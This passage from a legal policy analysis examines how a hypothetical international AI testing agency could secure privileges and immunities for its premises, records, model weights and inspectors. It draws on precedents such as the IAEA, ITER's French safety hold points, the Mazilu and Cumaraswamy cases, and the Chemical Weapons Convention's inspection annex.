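An organisation deals with its host daily over residence permits for staff, visas for delegates, police protection and value added tax. A headquarters agreement covers these matters in more detail than a treaty for all members could. It can also usually be concluded quickly, because only two parties have to agree. The IAEA signed its agreement with Austria less than five months after the Statute took effect.

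The general agreements allow separate terms with individual states. The 1947 convention on the UN's specialized agencies does not limit the privileges and immunities a host state may grant, and it lets a state and an agency make a supplementary agreement "extending or curtailing" the standard protections. Under INTERPOL's new treaty, a headquarters agreement prevails over the treaty if the two conflict.

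The host is not always the most generous member and may want to curtail immunities. When Italy joined the 1947 convention, it declared that if an agency set up its headquarters or a regional office there, Italy could use a supplementary agreement to limit the agency's immunity from suit and its officials' immunity and tax exemption. The Agency's founders will have the most influence over such terms while several states are still competing for the seat, because H has less reason to compromise once the Agency has installed its computers and moved its staff there.

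However good its terms, the agreement stops at H's border, and it too may need approval from H's parliament.

### Making the promise law at home

As with legal capacity, some states need a statute before their courts can apply an immunities agreement. Under the 1947 convention, a state should be "in a position under its own law" to carry out the terms when it joins. IRENA's agreement has the same rule. Neither treaty has a procedure for checking this, so a missing statute may go unnoticed until there is a dispute, for example over a customs officer opening an organization's box.

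In the United States, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 lets the President designate an organisation by executive order, without a separate vote in Congress. The President can do this only if the United States takes part in the organisation under a treaty, or under an Act of Congress that authorises or funds participation. A designated organisation gets legal capacity, tax exemptions, protection for its archives and the same immunity from suit as foreign governments. The Supreme Court read this immunity narrowly in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019).

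The President can also limit or revoke a designation. Ronald Reagan designated INTERPOL in 1983 but withheld several of the Act's protections, including the inviolability of its archives and immunity from search. Barack Obama granted these by executive order in 2009.

President Trump's designation of the Board of Peace on 16 January 2026 tested the condition that Congress set. The Board is a new body that grew out of his plan for Gaza. The order, *Designating the Board of Peace as a Public International Organization* (Federal Register, 2026), finds that the United States participates in the Board within the meaning of the Act. IRIS, a French research institute, points out that the Board's Charter took effect only on 22 January, so the President had designated an organisation that did not yet exist.

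Just Security's *Some Questions About Trump's Executive Order Granting Privileges and Immunities* raises the more serious doubt, which is whether the President had the power to do this without further legislation. An earlier Just Security analysis concluded that the Board would need Congress to authorise its immunities if it operated in the United States. In April 2026 a U.S. senator introduced the *PEACE Act* (2026), a bill to block any funding for the Board that Congress had not authorised.

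The critics seem to have the better argument on the wording of the 1945 Act, because a presidential finding is not a treaty or an Act of Congress. The dispute also matters for an AI body, because the United States has joined neither the 1947 convention nor the IAEA's agreement and would probably protect the Agency through this Act. If the United States joined by executive agreement alone, a company suing the Agency could argue that the designation was void.

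In the United Kingdom, the International Organisations Act 1968 lets the government confer legal capacity and immunities by an Order in Council, as it did to make the International Tin Council a legal person. Both Houses of Parliament must first approve a draft. For an organisation to which the United Kingdom belongs, the order may not give more protection than the country's international agreements require. If those agreements are vague, the order will be uncertain too.

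Where the International Organisations Act 1968 did not cover a body, the UK Parliament had to legislate again. The International Organisations Act 2005 dealt with specific bodies, including the International Criminal Court and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which has no founding treaty. An AI body created by a political declaration between governments would face the same difficulty and might wait years for parliamentary time.

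Switzerland competes for headquarters, and its Host State Act of 2007, in force since January 2008, lists the protections it can offer, including immunity from suit and execution, exemption from taxes and military service, and freedom to move funds. The government negotiates with each institution over which protections the institution will receive. The Act also allows financial support and help with land and buildings. It covers a wide range of institutions, including Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which has private as well as public members. An AI body that states had not founded by treaty could therefore obtain immunities in Switzerland that the UK could not grant without a new statute, though they would have no effect outside Switzerland.

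### What states leave out when they join

A state may join an immunities agreement but exclude certain clauses by a reservation. Governments most often do this to keep authority over their own citizens. When the United States joined the 1946 convention, it excluded American nationals and permanent residents from the tax and national service exemptions. Canada kept the right to tax Canadian citizens living in Canada. Armenia excluded its citizens from the national service exemption.

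When a member reserves the right to tax staff salaries, colleagues in the same job can take home different pay, and that member collects revenue from a budget that all members fund. The UN deals with both problems by refunding the tax to those staff, using money that it would otherwise credit to the member that taxed them. If N made such a reservation, the Agency would need a fund for similar refunds, or its inspector from N would take home less than the others.

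Other reservations limit how disputes can be settled. Russia, Cuba, Qatar, Romania and others let the International Court of Justice rule on an abuse of immunity under the 1947 convention only if all sides agree in each case, and China and Oman have reserved their position on the Court's role in disputes over the convention. A dispute between the Agency and a state with such a reservation could therefore continue with nobody able to settle it. The Netherlands declared in 1980 that such reservations were incompatible with the convention's purpose, but did not formally object. The IAEA records that Bulgaria, which had made similar reservations to the nuclear agreement, withdrew one of them in 1994 and so accepted the Court's opinions as decisive.

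One clause of the 1947 convention promises agencies treatment as good as any government's in the priority and price of their telecommunications. The United Kingdom, Norway, New Zealand and several others replied that no government could fully comply until all did. Even the International Telecommunication Union announced that it would not claim the benefit. Separately, Lithuania refused to let agencies buy land because its constitution did not permit it.

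At least 26 of the IAEA agreement's 100 parties have attached a reservation or declaration, according to Verdragenbank's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Protection is therefore less uniform than a list of parties suggests.

INTERPOL's drafters instead wrote some of the usual exceptions into the treaty. A state has to give its own nationals and permanent residents immunity only for official acts. No official has immunity for traffic offences or in civil claims over road accidents, an exception that France had once made by reservation. If a dispute with a state cannot be settled by negotiation, it goes to binding arbitration, not to the International Court of Justice. States may still make reservations compatible with the treaty's purpose, but they have fewer reasons to. These terms give everyone less protection, and N could tax its inspector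 without making a reservation.

### Cover before ratification, and without it

Governments can agree to apply a treaty provisionally, before it formally takes effect for them. In 1947 the Assembly only recommended something similar, asking states to give the agencies the convention's benefits "as far as possible" until they joined. The 1997 immunities agreement for the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea lets a state that intends to join notify the depositary that it will apply the agreement provisionally for up to two years. INTERPOL's agreement has no such clause.

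Provisional application helps most where the government can act on its own authority, for instance by issuing visas or staying out of the organisation's offices. It helps less with taxes and lawsuits. If a state's tax law has no exemption for the organisation, the government's promise may bind the state internationally while its tax office continues to tax the organisation.

If no treaty applies, an organisation may argue that it is immune under customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise when states consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. In 1985 the Dutch Supreme Court accepted this argument in a case that a former employee had brought against the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague. It held that, even without a treaty, an organisation is in principle immune in disputes closely connected with its tasks. English judges rejected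 the argument. In one of the Tin Council cases, Mr Justice Bingham held that an international organisation has no immunity in England beyond what legislation gives it.

Supporters of a customary rule point to the many treaties that grant much the same protections. UIA's *International Associations Statutes Series* also notes that custom has spread many UN practices to bodies outside the 1947 convention. But the treaties can support either side. States may have signed them because they thought immunity was already the law, or because they thought it was not and wanted to create it. Many treaties also give different organisations different levels of protection, which makes it hard to say what the common rule would be.

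The second reading seems more convincing. INTERPOL would probably not have spent years negotiating with individual states, and then with all of them, if its lawyers had trusted custom to protect it. The question matters less for members, because a member that has accepted a clause like Article XV already owes the organisation the privileges and immunities it needs. It matters most in P, which has promised nothing. If a company sued the Agency there, the Agency could claim immunity under custom, but it should not send inspectors or secrets to P in the hope that a court would agree.

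### From signature to full cover: the Agency's timetable

Suppose the Agency's founders follow the IAEA and IRENA and leave the details for later. H can act quickly, as Switzerland can, while M needs new legislation, as Britain would. The timetable below uses the IAEA and IRENA intervals where they are known, but M's date is a guess.

| Time after signature | What happens | Protection the Agency then has |
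|---|---|---|
| Start | States sign the founding treaty | None |
| 18 months | Enough states ratify, and the treaty takes effect | The general clause, in the states that have ratified |
| About 2 years | H and the Agency conclude a headquarters agreement | Detailed cover for offices, accounts and staff in H |
| About 4 years | The Agency's members approve a general immunities agreement | No change until states ratify it |
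| About 5 years | The first members ratify | Detailed cover in those states |
| 6 to 7 years | M passes its legislation and ratifies | Detailed cover in M, subject to any reservations |
| 9 years | About 20 members have ratified | Detailed cover in a minority of members if membership is broad |
| 60 years or more | Late ratifications continue | Still incomplete |

The dangerous period is between the second year and the seventh. The Agency has staff, money and a working laboratory in H, and its members will expect inspections. But in M, only a general clause protects its inspectors, and M's courts may not be able to apply it. Even a friendly government in M may be unable to stop a judge from ordering the seizure of an inspector's laptop.

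The founders could shorten this period considerably. They could follow the Monetary Fund and put the protections that inspections depend on into the founding treaty, leaving matters such as duty-free furniture for a later agreement. They could also draft the headquarters and immunities agreements alongside the treaty, with a clause on provisional application. Most usefully, the treaty could require each state to have its legislation in force before it deposits its ratification. That would delay the treaty's start, and some governments would use it as an excuse to wait, but the Agency would know when M joined that its inspectors could safely go there.

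## What is protected: premises, money, records and computer systems

When an immunities agreement takes effect in a state, it limits what that state's judges, police and tax officials may do to the organisation. Three short sections of the 1946 convention on the UN (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 1950) give the UN very broad protection from lawsuits, seizure, entry and search. The only exception they state is for lawsuits that the UN agrees to face. The 2013 IRENA agreement repeats these sections almost word for word.

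Two recent texts from the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office are narrower. The *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme* (2024) founds the organisation through which the United Kingdom, Italy and Japan manage their joint combat aircraft. The *Host Country Agreement* (2024) covers the UK office of the European Forest Institute, a research body with its own founding treaty.

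| Protection | UN (1946) | Combat aircraft organisation (2023) | Forest institute in the UK (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit | Immune unless it consents | Immune, except in some contract disputes, counterclaims and traffic cases | Immune for official activities, except for arbitration awards, counterclaims and traffic cases |
| Execution | Immune even if it consents to suit | Immune, with the same exceptions; its governing committee can consent | Immune, except to enforce certain awards and judgments |
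| Premises | Inviolable | Inviolable; consent to entry presumed in an emergency | The same, and the office may not shelter fugitives |
| Archives | All documents it owns or holds | Records, documents, photographs, films and recordings | Also computer programs and data on discs or tapes |
| Money | Free of financial controls | Free of controls, but subject to any party's sanctions | Free of financial controls |
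| Override | None | National arms control law, for imports and exports | Any measure the UK considers useful for national security or law and order |

### Lawsuits and seizure

Immunity from "every form of legal process" covers court orders as well as claims for damages. A judge in M could not order the Agency to produce a document or cancel an inspection, and would have to dismiss a company's claim unless the Agency agreed to be sued.

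The aircraft convention lets people sue over a contract only if the contract has no arbitration clause or other binding way to settle disputes. The organisation loses its immunity without such a clause, so it has a good reason to put one in every contract. On the same terms, the Agency's landlord in H could always take a contract dispute to either an arbitrator or a judge. The company in M could do neither if it wanted to challenge a test result, because it has no contract with the Agency.

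In the aircraft organisation, the chief executive can agree to a lawsuit, but only the committee of the three governments can agree to the seizure of property to pay a judgment. This division would suit the Agency, whose director might reasonably let a court settle a dispute but should not, acting alone, be able to expose the test servers to seizure.

The forest agreement shows how easily drafters can write inconsistent exceptions to immunity. One paragraph removes the institute's immunity from both suit and execution when its vehicle injures someone. The next protects all its property from seizure except to satisfy arbitration awards and judgments on counterclaims. An injured pedestrian could clearly sue, but the institute could argue that its bank account was still immune from seizure.

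### Premises

Inviolability bars anyone acting with public authority, including police officers, bailiffs and building inspectors, from entering without the organisation's consent. It applies only to places that count as premises. For the aircraft organisation, premises are the land, buildings or parts of buildings that it has agreed with the host or notified to the host. If the Agency rented a locked room in a commercial data centre in H, it would need to notify H of the room before moving any servers in.

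Both British texts presume consent to entry in a fire or another emergency that needs prompt action. Under the aircraft convention, the authorities need only reasonable cause to believe that an emergency is about to occur. That is sensible for a burning building, but in a laboratory that tests dangerous AI models, H's police could argue that a model that seemed to be breaking out of its test environment was an emergency too. They might be right, but they could also do damage by unplugging the wrong machine, so the Agency and H should agree in advance what counts as an emergency and who will enter.

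The host must also protect the aircraft organisation's premises against intruders and use its best efforts to see that they have power and communications. These duties are minor for an office, but a laboratory full of AI chips cannot work without a large and steady supply of electricity.

Article 13 of the forest institute's agreement weakens its protections by leaving the UK free to take any measure that "it considers useful" for protecting national security or keeping public order. The UK decides for itself what is useful. This may never matter to a forestry office. But most governments would regard the contents of an AI laboratory as a matter of national security, so the same clause in the Agency's headquarters agreement would let H search the building almost whenever it chose.

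### Taxes, customs and currency

The tax exemptions vary less. An organisation pays no direct taxes, such as income tax, but it pays charges for services such as water. It normally pays sales tax or value added tax at the time of purchase and gets it back on large purchases. It can import goods for its own use without duty but can sell them locally only on terms the host accepts. The freedom to hold and move currency dates from a time when many governments rationed foreign exchange, and it still lets an organisation pay staff abroad when the host is short of dollars. The aircraft organisation has to consult the host during such a shortage, and its freedom is subject to sanctions imposed by any one of the three parties.

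The customs clause could matter most to an AI body. IRENA's imports and exports for official use are exempt from prohibitions and restrictions as well as from duties. The same wording, read literally, would let the Agency carry advanced chips or a copy of a model across a border despite national export controls. Governments are unlikely to accept that. The three aircraft partners kept their own organisation subject to their arms control laws, even though they founded it to build a weapon together. The Agency's founders will probably have to agree a list of equipment and models that it may move, because otherwise M could stop a test by refusing a licence.

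### Communications

The UN formula bans censorship of official correspondence and permits codes, couriers and sealed bags. Whether it also bans eavesdropping is less clear, since an intelligence service can copy a message without changing or delaying it. IRENA's drafters mentioned electronic communications, but only in the clause that promises rates and priority as good as those other governments get.

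The forest agreement goes further. It bars "any form of interception or interference", expressly allows encryption, and covers messages between the institute and third parties. The Agency would need this last protection if it tested a model remotely by sending questions from H to a company's servers in M, because anyone who read the traffic would learn the test questions and the model's weaknesses.

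### Do model weights count as archives?

The Agency would hold written test results, logs of each step of a test, and sometimes a copy of a model's weights, the numbers a company sets by training, which determine how the model behaves. Test results are documents on any reading and logs are records, but it is harder to say whether weights belong to an archive. Nobody reads them for information, and a computer uses them more like a program.

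Under the 1946 wording, the Agency has two arguments for protecting the weights. First, the text protects documents the UN holds as well as those it owns, so it should not matter that the weights belong to the company. Second, if a judge decided that weights were not a document, the Agency could still argue that the disk storing them is its own property and therefore protected from search. IRENA's agreement strengthens the second argument by defining property to include anything the organisation administers for its functions. The aircraft convention's definition of archives does not mention software or data, although the project will produce a great deal of both. A court could extend the definition because its list is introduced by "includes", but the forest agreement's wording avoids that need by naming computer programs and data.

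The Agency's treaty should do the same and name weights, code, logs and test questions in any format. Adding these few words would not make the treaty harder to negotiate, and the Agency would not have to persuade a judge who has never seen a weights file that such files are protected.

Even a perfect definition protects only what the Agency itself owns or holds. In a 1987 case about the International Tin Council, the House of Lords held that documents were no longer part of the Council's archives once its officials, acting with authority, had given them to outsiders. If the Agency sends its report to M's government, a court in M may be able to order that government to disclose it. The company's local courts can likewise order the company to disclose its own logs of the test. The Agency could reduce both risks by keeping the only copy of sensitive results and letting government officials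 read it on the Agency's premises.

### Leaked records

Thieves and leakers can also circulate an organisation's records. The leading British decision is *R (Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2018). It concerned the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean, whose inhabitants Britain had removed to make way for an American military base. In 2010 Britain declared a marine reserve around the islands. WikiLeaks then released a cable from the US embassy in London, which reported that a British official had suggested the reserve would in effect end the islanders' hopes of return. Olivier Bancoult, who led the islanders' campaign, wanted to use the cable to show that the reserve had an improper purpose.

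The government objected to the use of a leaked cable as evidence, because embassy archives and correspondence are inviolable under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. The Supreme Court held that the lower court should have admitted the cable, since there was no evidence that the leaked copy came from the London embassy's archive, and copies had existed elsewhere in the US government. According to the leading judgment, such a document can also lose its protection once it is in the public domain. Bancoult still lost, because the judges in the majority thought the cable would not have changed the result.

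*Bancoult* is about diplomats, but the UN conventions also use the word "inviolable", so a British judge would probably start from this case if someone leaked the Agency's files. Under *Bancoult*, a leaked test report could be used as evidence against the company, particularly if the copy might have come from the company or a member government. Marking every copy so that the Agency could prove its origin would help prevent this, at least until the report was widely available online.

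A court ruling comes too late to protect model weights that have been copied, because anyone with a copy can run the model. Inviolability also binds only governments, so it places no duty on thieves. In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross disclosed that hackers had accessed the personal data of more than 515,000 people, many of them separated from their families by war or disaster. The data was on servers hosted by an outside company in Switzerland, where the Committee has extensive legal protection.

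### Data on someone else's computers

Suppose the Agency stores its logs with a commercial cloud provider in a third state, C. The 1946 text protects archives "wherever located", but it binds only the states that are party to it. If C is not a party, its police can search the provider's data centre like any other building. If C is a party, the search is unlawful, but it may still happen, because the police will probably serve their order on the provider and may not know whose data they are taking. The forest agreement expressly limits its protection from seizure to property in the UK.

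The provider's home state also matters. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are abroad. The Agency could resist such an order only if the President had designated it under the 1945 Act, which protects archives, and it learned of the order in time.

Encryption solves part of this problem. If only the Agency has the keys, the provider can hand over only scrambled data. This works for stored logs but less well for a model under test, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to run them. Some chips keep the decrypted data in a sealed area that the provider can't normally read, but the Agency then has to trust the chip's designer. Encryption also can't stop a provider from cutting off a customer, as sanctions have forced some to do.

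In 2017 Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of important state databases in a government data centre there, so that the Estonian state could keep working if an attack disabled its systems at home. This arrangement, known as a data embassy, needed a special treaty because the Vienna Convention protects diplomatic missions, and a server room with no diplomats is not clearly one. Under the treaty, Luxembourg's officials may not enter the space without Estonia's consent, and the data and equipment are immune from search and seizure.

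The International Committee of the Red Cross opened a delegation for cyberspace in Luxembourg in 2022, under an agreement with the government, to work out how to hold humanitarian data securely.

The Agency could copy this arrangement for a backup site. It should run hazardous models only on its own machines, in H or at another site with treaty protection, and use commercial clouds only for encrypted storage. Its general immunities agreement could also forbid members from ordering a contractor to disclose the Agency's data. Its cloud contract could require the provider to report any such order and refer the authorities to the Agency. Neither clause would bind C if C stayed outside the treaty.

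### Local law still applies

An organisation with immunity must still follow the fire code. Both British texts require everyone they protect to respect local law, and the aircraft organisation must also cooperate with the authorities on policing, public health and labour inspection.

The difference is what the UK can do if an organisation refuses to comply. It could take the forest institute to three arbitrators, whose decision would be final. Disputes between the aircraft organisation and its members are limited to consultation, so if the organisation ignored a fire regulation, the UK could only keep talking to it. That may be tolerable for an office whose members are three friendly governments, but a host would want a stronger remedy against a laboratory that could harm its neighbours.

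### ITER and the French nuclear regulator

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache in southern France. The members of the organisation building it are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear energy community. France takes part only through Euratom, so it needed a separate headquarters agreement to bring the organisation's immunities into French law, according to the ITER Organization.

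The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) gives ITER the immunities its functions require. Article 14 obliges ITER to observe French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, workplace safety, the environment and a few related subjects. Under Article 12, immunity does not reduce this duty. Even a majority of ITER's council cannot decide an Article 14 matter without Euratom's agreement.

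The ITER headquarters agreement, published in *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2008), allows inspections even though the premises are inviolable. The French authorities and ITER's director-general agree a programme that sets a minimum and maximum number of visits, some of them unannounced. For nuclear safety, the initial range was five to ten visits a year. The director-general is deemed to have consented to every visit in the programme and to any visit prompted by an anomaly the authorities have found. Other visits need actual consent, except in a fire or similar event.

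France can also act on what its inspectors find. It first notifies ITER of the corrections it wants. If the two sides find no solution within a set time, France may impose protective measures, and in an emergency it may order ITER to suspend operations. If the danger is serious and imminent, it may act without waiting. ITER pays into a fund for dismantling the reactor, but France bears any increase in dismantling costs that results from changes in French law, unless those changes follow from new international standards.

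### The halt of 2022

France authorised the ITER installation in 2012. A year later the French nuclear regulator, ASN, set a hold point, a stage at which ITER had to stop until ASN let it continue. *Tokamak assembly hold point* (Perrier, 2022) describes the step awaiting approval as welding together the first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber in which fusion will take place. ITER considered this step irreversible.

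On 1 February 2021, ITER asked for permission to begin assembling the tokamak inside its cryostat. Almost a year later, ASN replied in *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (2022) that assembly could not begin. ITER had not shown that it could keep workers' exposure to radiation within limits, and it had not finished designing the shielding. Heavier shielding would put more weight on the concrete slab under the reactor, and ITER's model of the slab left out recent design changes and the slab's known separation from some of its earthquake bearings. The first two vessel sections were also slightly the wrong shape, so the planned welding method might not work. ASN urged ITER to do nothing to those sections that would be hard to undo, and to review the design thoroughly, preferably with outsiders.

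ITER's public account was milder. Perrier, who ran its safety department, called hold points a customary part of nuclear regulation and wrote that the decision had not affected the schedule so far. In that account, ITER promised the regulator more analysis, as an ordinary French operator would, and did not claim immunity.

In May 2022 ITER lowered the first module, which weighs about 1,200 tonnes, into the reactor pit, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER component removed for repairs*. Its engineers had hoped to correct the vessel's shape there, but faults in the thermal shield's cooling pipes made that impossible, so ITER had to take the module out again. Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, said in World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*, "We have no other solution but to remove it".

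ITER itself identified the problem with the vessel's shape, and ASN's letter does not mention the cooling pipes, so the regulator should not be credited with catching these faults. The second module was months from completion, so ITER might have discovered the pipe faults before it welded anything. Still, the hold point kept ITER from making the joint permanent while the questions about shape, weight and radiation were open.

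The hold point remained in place long after 2022, when it was hoped ASN would lift it. By the end of 2025, three of the nine vessel sections were in the pit, but according to ASNR, ASN's successor, the organisation still needed authorisation to assemble the vessel and planned to apply in 2026. Repairs took up much of that time, so the length of the delay is not a fair measure of how much regulation slowed the project.

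A better measure is the dispute over whether ITER's vacuum vessel was pressure equipment. French and European rules classed it that way because they were based on ordinary nuclear reactors, where pressure is the main force on the structure. In ITER's vessel, magnetic forces matter far more. ITER applied for an exemption in March 2025, and the regulator granted it on 14 April 2026 after an expert assessment and a two-week public consultation (ASNR, 2026). According to *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (Nuclear News, 2026), the regulator still oversees the vessel's design and manufacture. The exemption took thirteen months, but ITER went through the regulator and did not try to exempt itself.

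### A laboratory for hazardous models

The Agency might run models in H that could help someone build a weapon or attack computer networks. H's residents would be closest to some of the danger, and H's government would find it hard to explain why its own safety inspectors had to stay outside. ITER's founders faced a similar problem. They kept the immunity that protected the organisation's independence but gave it up in a few areas of safety. H and the Agency could likewise agree to give up immunity for the physical security of the laboratory, the isolation of its networks, and the storage and deletion of weights.

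Hold points would also suit AI testing, because some of its steps are hard to reverse too. The Agency could be required to get approval before it first loads a model above an agreed level of capability, or before it connects one to the internet. A programme of visits with deemed consent would let inspectors arrive unannounced without giving the police a general right of entry.

ITER is a weaker guide on secrecy. Its members share the knowledge the project produces, so a French inspector who looks at a weld learns little that another member wants to hide. An inspector from H, however, might see the weights of a model from M, whose maker competes with companies in H. The agreement could restrict inspectors to the containment systems and bar them from seeing weights and results. That might not satisfy M, because detailed knowledge of the containment systems could help someone steal the weights.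 The founders could instead appoint inspectors from several states, but H would then have to trust foreigners with its residents' safety.

The power to suspend operations carries a similar risk, because H could use it to stop an awkward test of a model made by one of its own companies. The Agency's founders could let H stop any test at once but make the order lapse after, say, ten days unless independent arbitrators confirmed it. ITER has no such time limit, but a reactor that takes decades to build can tolerate a long dispute. A laboratory that waited a year for an answer, as ITER did in 2021, would be testing models that their makers had already replaced.

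France also had an experienced nuclear regulator and a body of nuclear law before ITER arrived. Few states have anything comparable for AI laboratories, so a promise to obey H's safety law might commit the Agency to very little. In that case the founders would have to write the safety rules themselves, attach them to the headquarters agreement, and pay for inspectors who know enough to enforce them.

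## How staff, experts and inspectors are protected

A government that cannot enter an organisation's office can still put pressure on the people who work there. It could arrest an inspector at the airport or prosecute an adviser over a report. Immunities agreements therefore protect people as well as property, but they divide people into classes and give most of them less protection than a diplomat receives.

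### Delegates, officials and experts

The 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities covers four classes of people: delegates, who represent their governments at meetings; senior officials, meaning the Secretary-General and the ranks immediately below; other staff, who have ordinary employment contracts; and experts on mission, who are not staff but carry out a task for the UN, such as writing a report or observing a ceasefire.

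| Class | Lawsuits and prosecution | Arrest | Protection from their own state | Who can waive immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates | Immune for official acts | Immune on duty and on the journey | None | Their government |
| Senior officials | Immune as diplomats are | Immune | At least for official acts | The Secretary-General, or the Security Council for the Secretary-General |
| Other staff | Immune for official acts | Immune only for official acts | Yes | The Secretary-General |
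| Experts on mission | Immune for official acts | Immune during the mission | Yes | The Secretary-General |

An official act is something a person does as part of the job. If an Agency employee writes that a model is dangerous, the company can't sue that employee in M's courts. But an employee who hits a cyclist while driving to the beach can be sued. The Agency's director would have full diplomatic immunity, so a cyclist hit by the director could sue only if the Agency waived that immunity first. Immunity for official acts continues after the job ends, since otherwise the company could wait for the employee to retire and then sue.

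Staff have some benefits that experts lack, including a tax-free salary and exemption from military service. But experts, unlike ordinary staff, may not be arrested or detained during a mission, even over something unrelated to their work. This is probably because they make short trips to places where the local police may be hostile. Inspectors make the same kind of trip, so ordinary staff status alone would leave them at risk of arrest. The IAEA's immunities agreement avoids this by giving its inspectors, who are staff, the protections of experts as well while they are inspecting.

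### The expert who could not leave Romania

In 1985 a UN human rights body asked one of its members, Dumitru Mazilu of Romania, to write a report on human rights and youth. He did not go to Geneva to present it in 1987, and Romania told the UN that he had suffered a heart attack. Mazilu wrote that he was willing to travel but the authorities would not let him, and he complained of pressure on himself and his family.

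Romania argued that an expert's immunities begin only when the expert travels for the mission, and that in the expert's own country they cover at most the work itself. The International Court of Justice unanimously rejected this in an advisory opinion of 15 December 1989. It held that the convention protects anyone to whom the UN has entrusted a mission, for as long as the mission lasts and whether or not the person travels. Protection depends on the nature of the task rather than the person's administrative position. Mazilu's term on the human rights body had expired in 1987, but he remained an expert on mission because he still had a report to finish. The protection also applied against Romania, his own state, because it had made no reservation to that part of the convention.

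Romania had made a reservation about the Court's role in disputes, so the opinion was not binding. The Romanian government fell a week later, so it is not known whether it would have complied.

The ruling would matter to the Agency because much of its work could be done without travel. A computer scientist in N who analysed test logs for the Agency from home would be protected against N.

### Who decides whether an act was official

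In 1995 Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, gave a magazine interview about litigation in Malaysia's courts. Several plaintiffs, including two companies, sued him there for defamation and claimed $112 million in total. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan found that Cumaraswamy had been speaking in the course of his mission and was therefore immune. Malaysia's foreign minister sent the court a certificate that did not mention this finding, and the judge treated Annan's note as only an opinion.

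The International Court of Justice ruled for the UN on 29 April 1999. It agreed that the interview was part of the mission, since rapporteurs regularly speak to the press and the article repeatedly identified Cumaraswamy as one. It did not decide whether the remarks were defamatory. It held that the Secretary-General's finding creates a presumption that national courts may set aside only for "the most compelling reasons", but it did not explain what such a reason would be. The Court also held that Malaysia should have told its courts about the finding, and that those courts should have dealt with immunity first. The judges held unanimously that Cumaraswamy should not have to bear any costs the Malaysian courts had imposed on him.

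The argument for this rule is that the organisation knows what it asked the person to do. The argument against it is that the head of an organisation is hardly neutral. If the company in M claimed that an inspector had lied about its model, the Agency's director would decide whether a court could examine the Agency's own conduct.

The Court was interpreting the UN's convention, which does not cover the Agency. The founders could copy the presumption into their treaty and add a quick appeal to independent arbitrators. That would keep the question out of M's courts without leaving it entirely to the director. The founders should also require governments to pass the director's finding at once to the court hearing the case, because Cumaraswamy spent more than two years defending lawsuits that should have stopped at the start.

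### When the head must waive

The 1946 convention gives the Secretary-General "the right and the duty" to waive a staff member's or expert's immunity when the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the organisation. The 1947 convention sets the same two conditions for the agencies. Under both conventions, the organisation judges whether the conditions are met, so a victim who disagrees cannot ask a national court to order a waiver.

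Delegates, by contrast, speak for a government, so their own state has the duty to waive their immunity, on similar conditions, and the organisation has no say. If a delegate to the Agency's council passed secret test results to a company at home, the Agency could only ask that delegate's government to act.

### Why chemical inspectors need no further agreement

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and created an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Article VIII of the Convention contains the usual general clause on privileges and immunities and leaves the details to agreements with each member and with the host state. Under Article VIII alone, a state could have joined the Convention, accepted inspections and put off its immunities agreement for decades, as many IAEA members have done.

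Article VIII(51) prevents this. It provides that, "notwithstanding" the general clause, staff carrying out verification have the privileges and immunities set out in full in Part II, Section B, of the Convention's Verification Annex. A US commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, describes each annex as an integral part of the Convention with the same legal force as the articles. A state therefore accepts the inspectors' immunities on the day the Convention takes effect for it, without signing a separate agreement.

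This is how the United States became legally bound to give OPCW inspectors detailed protection, although it has joined neither the 1947 convention nor the IAEA's immunities agreement. Reservations are also harder to make, because the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids them for its articles and allows them for its annexes only if they are compatible with its purpose.

Some states still needed legislation before their courts could apply the annex, and the United Kingdom put the necessary provisions in its Chemical Weapons Act 1996. Article VIII(51) also covers only verification, so an OPCW inspector who attends a conference in a member state has to rely on the general clause and on whatever agreement that state has made.

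### A chemical inspection, step by step

Protection starts before inspectors travel, when the OPCW sends every member a list of proposed inspectors with their nationalities, ranks and qualifications. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state has thirty days after acknowledging the list to reject anyone on it in writing, and need not give a reason. Anyone it does not reject in that time is considered accepted. A rejected inspector cannot work in that state but can still inspect other states.

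A state may also object to an inspector later, but the objection takes effect only after thirty days. Once the OPCW has notified the state of an inspection, the state cannot seek to remove anyone named on the team. It therefore has to refuse individuals before it knows which site they will visit. If a state rejects so many people that inspections suffer, the OPCW's Director-General refers the matter to the Executive Council, a committee of member states.

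The state must also issue visas within the same thirty days of acknowledging the list. These must allow repeated entry and remain valid for at least two years, so that visa processing can't delay an inspection.

If the team changes planes in another member state, its members have the protection of diplomats in transit, and their papers, samples and equipment may not be searched. A state outside the Convention does not owe them these protections, so the choice of route matters. The inspected state must let the team in immediately and, where necessary, help it reach the site within twelve hours of landing.

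From arrival to departure, the inspectors have most of a diplomat's personal protections. The police may not arrest them, enter their lodgings or read their papers, and the courts may not try them for crimes, even those unrelated to their work. For these visits, the drafters returned to the diplomatic model that states had rejected for UN staff in 1945. They left out the rule that keeps diplomats subject to their home courts, a rule that could not apply to inspectors.

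The team's equipment is less protected than its papers. The inspected state may check each item at the border, with the inspectors present, against a list that all the members have approved. It may refuse any item that does not match its description or lacks the OPCW's authentication. Samples are inviolable too, but hazardous ones must travel under the ordinary transport rules.

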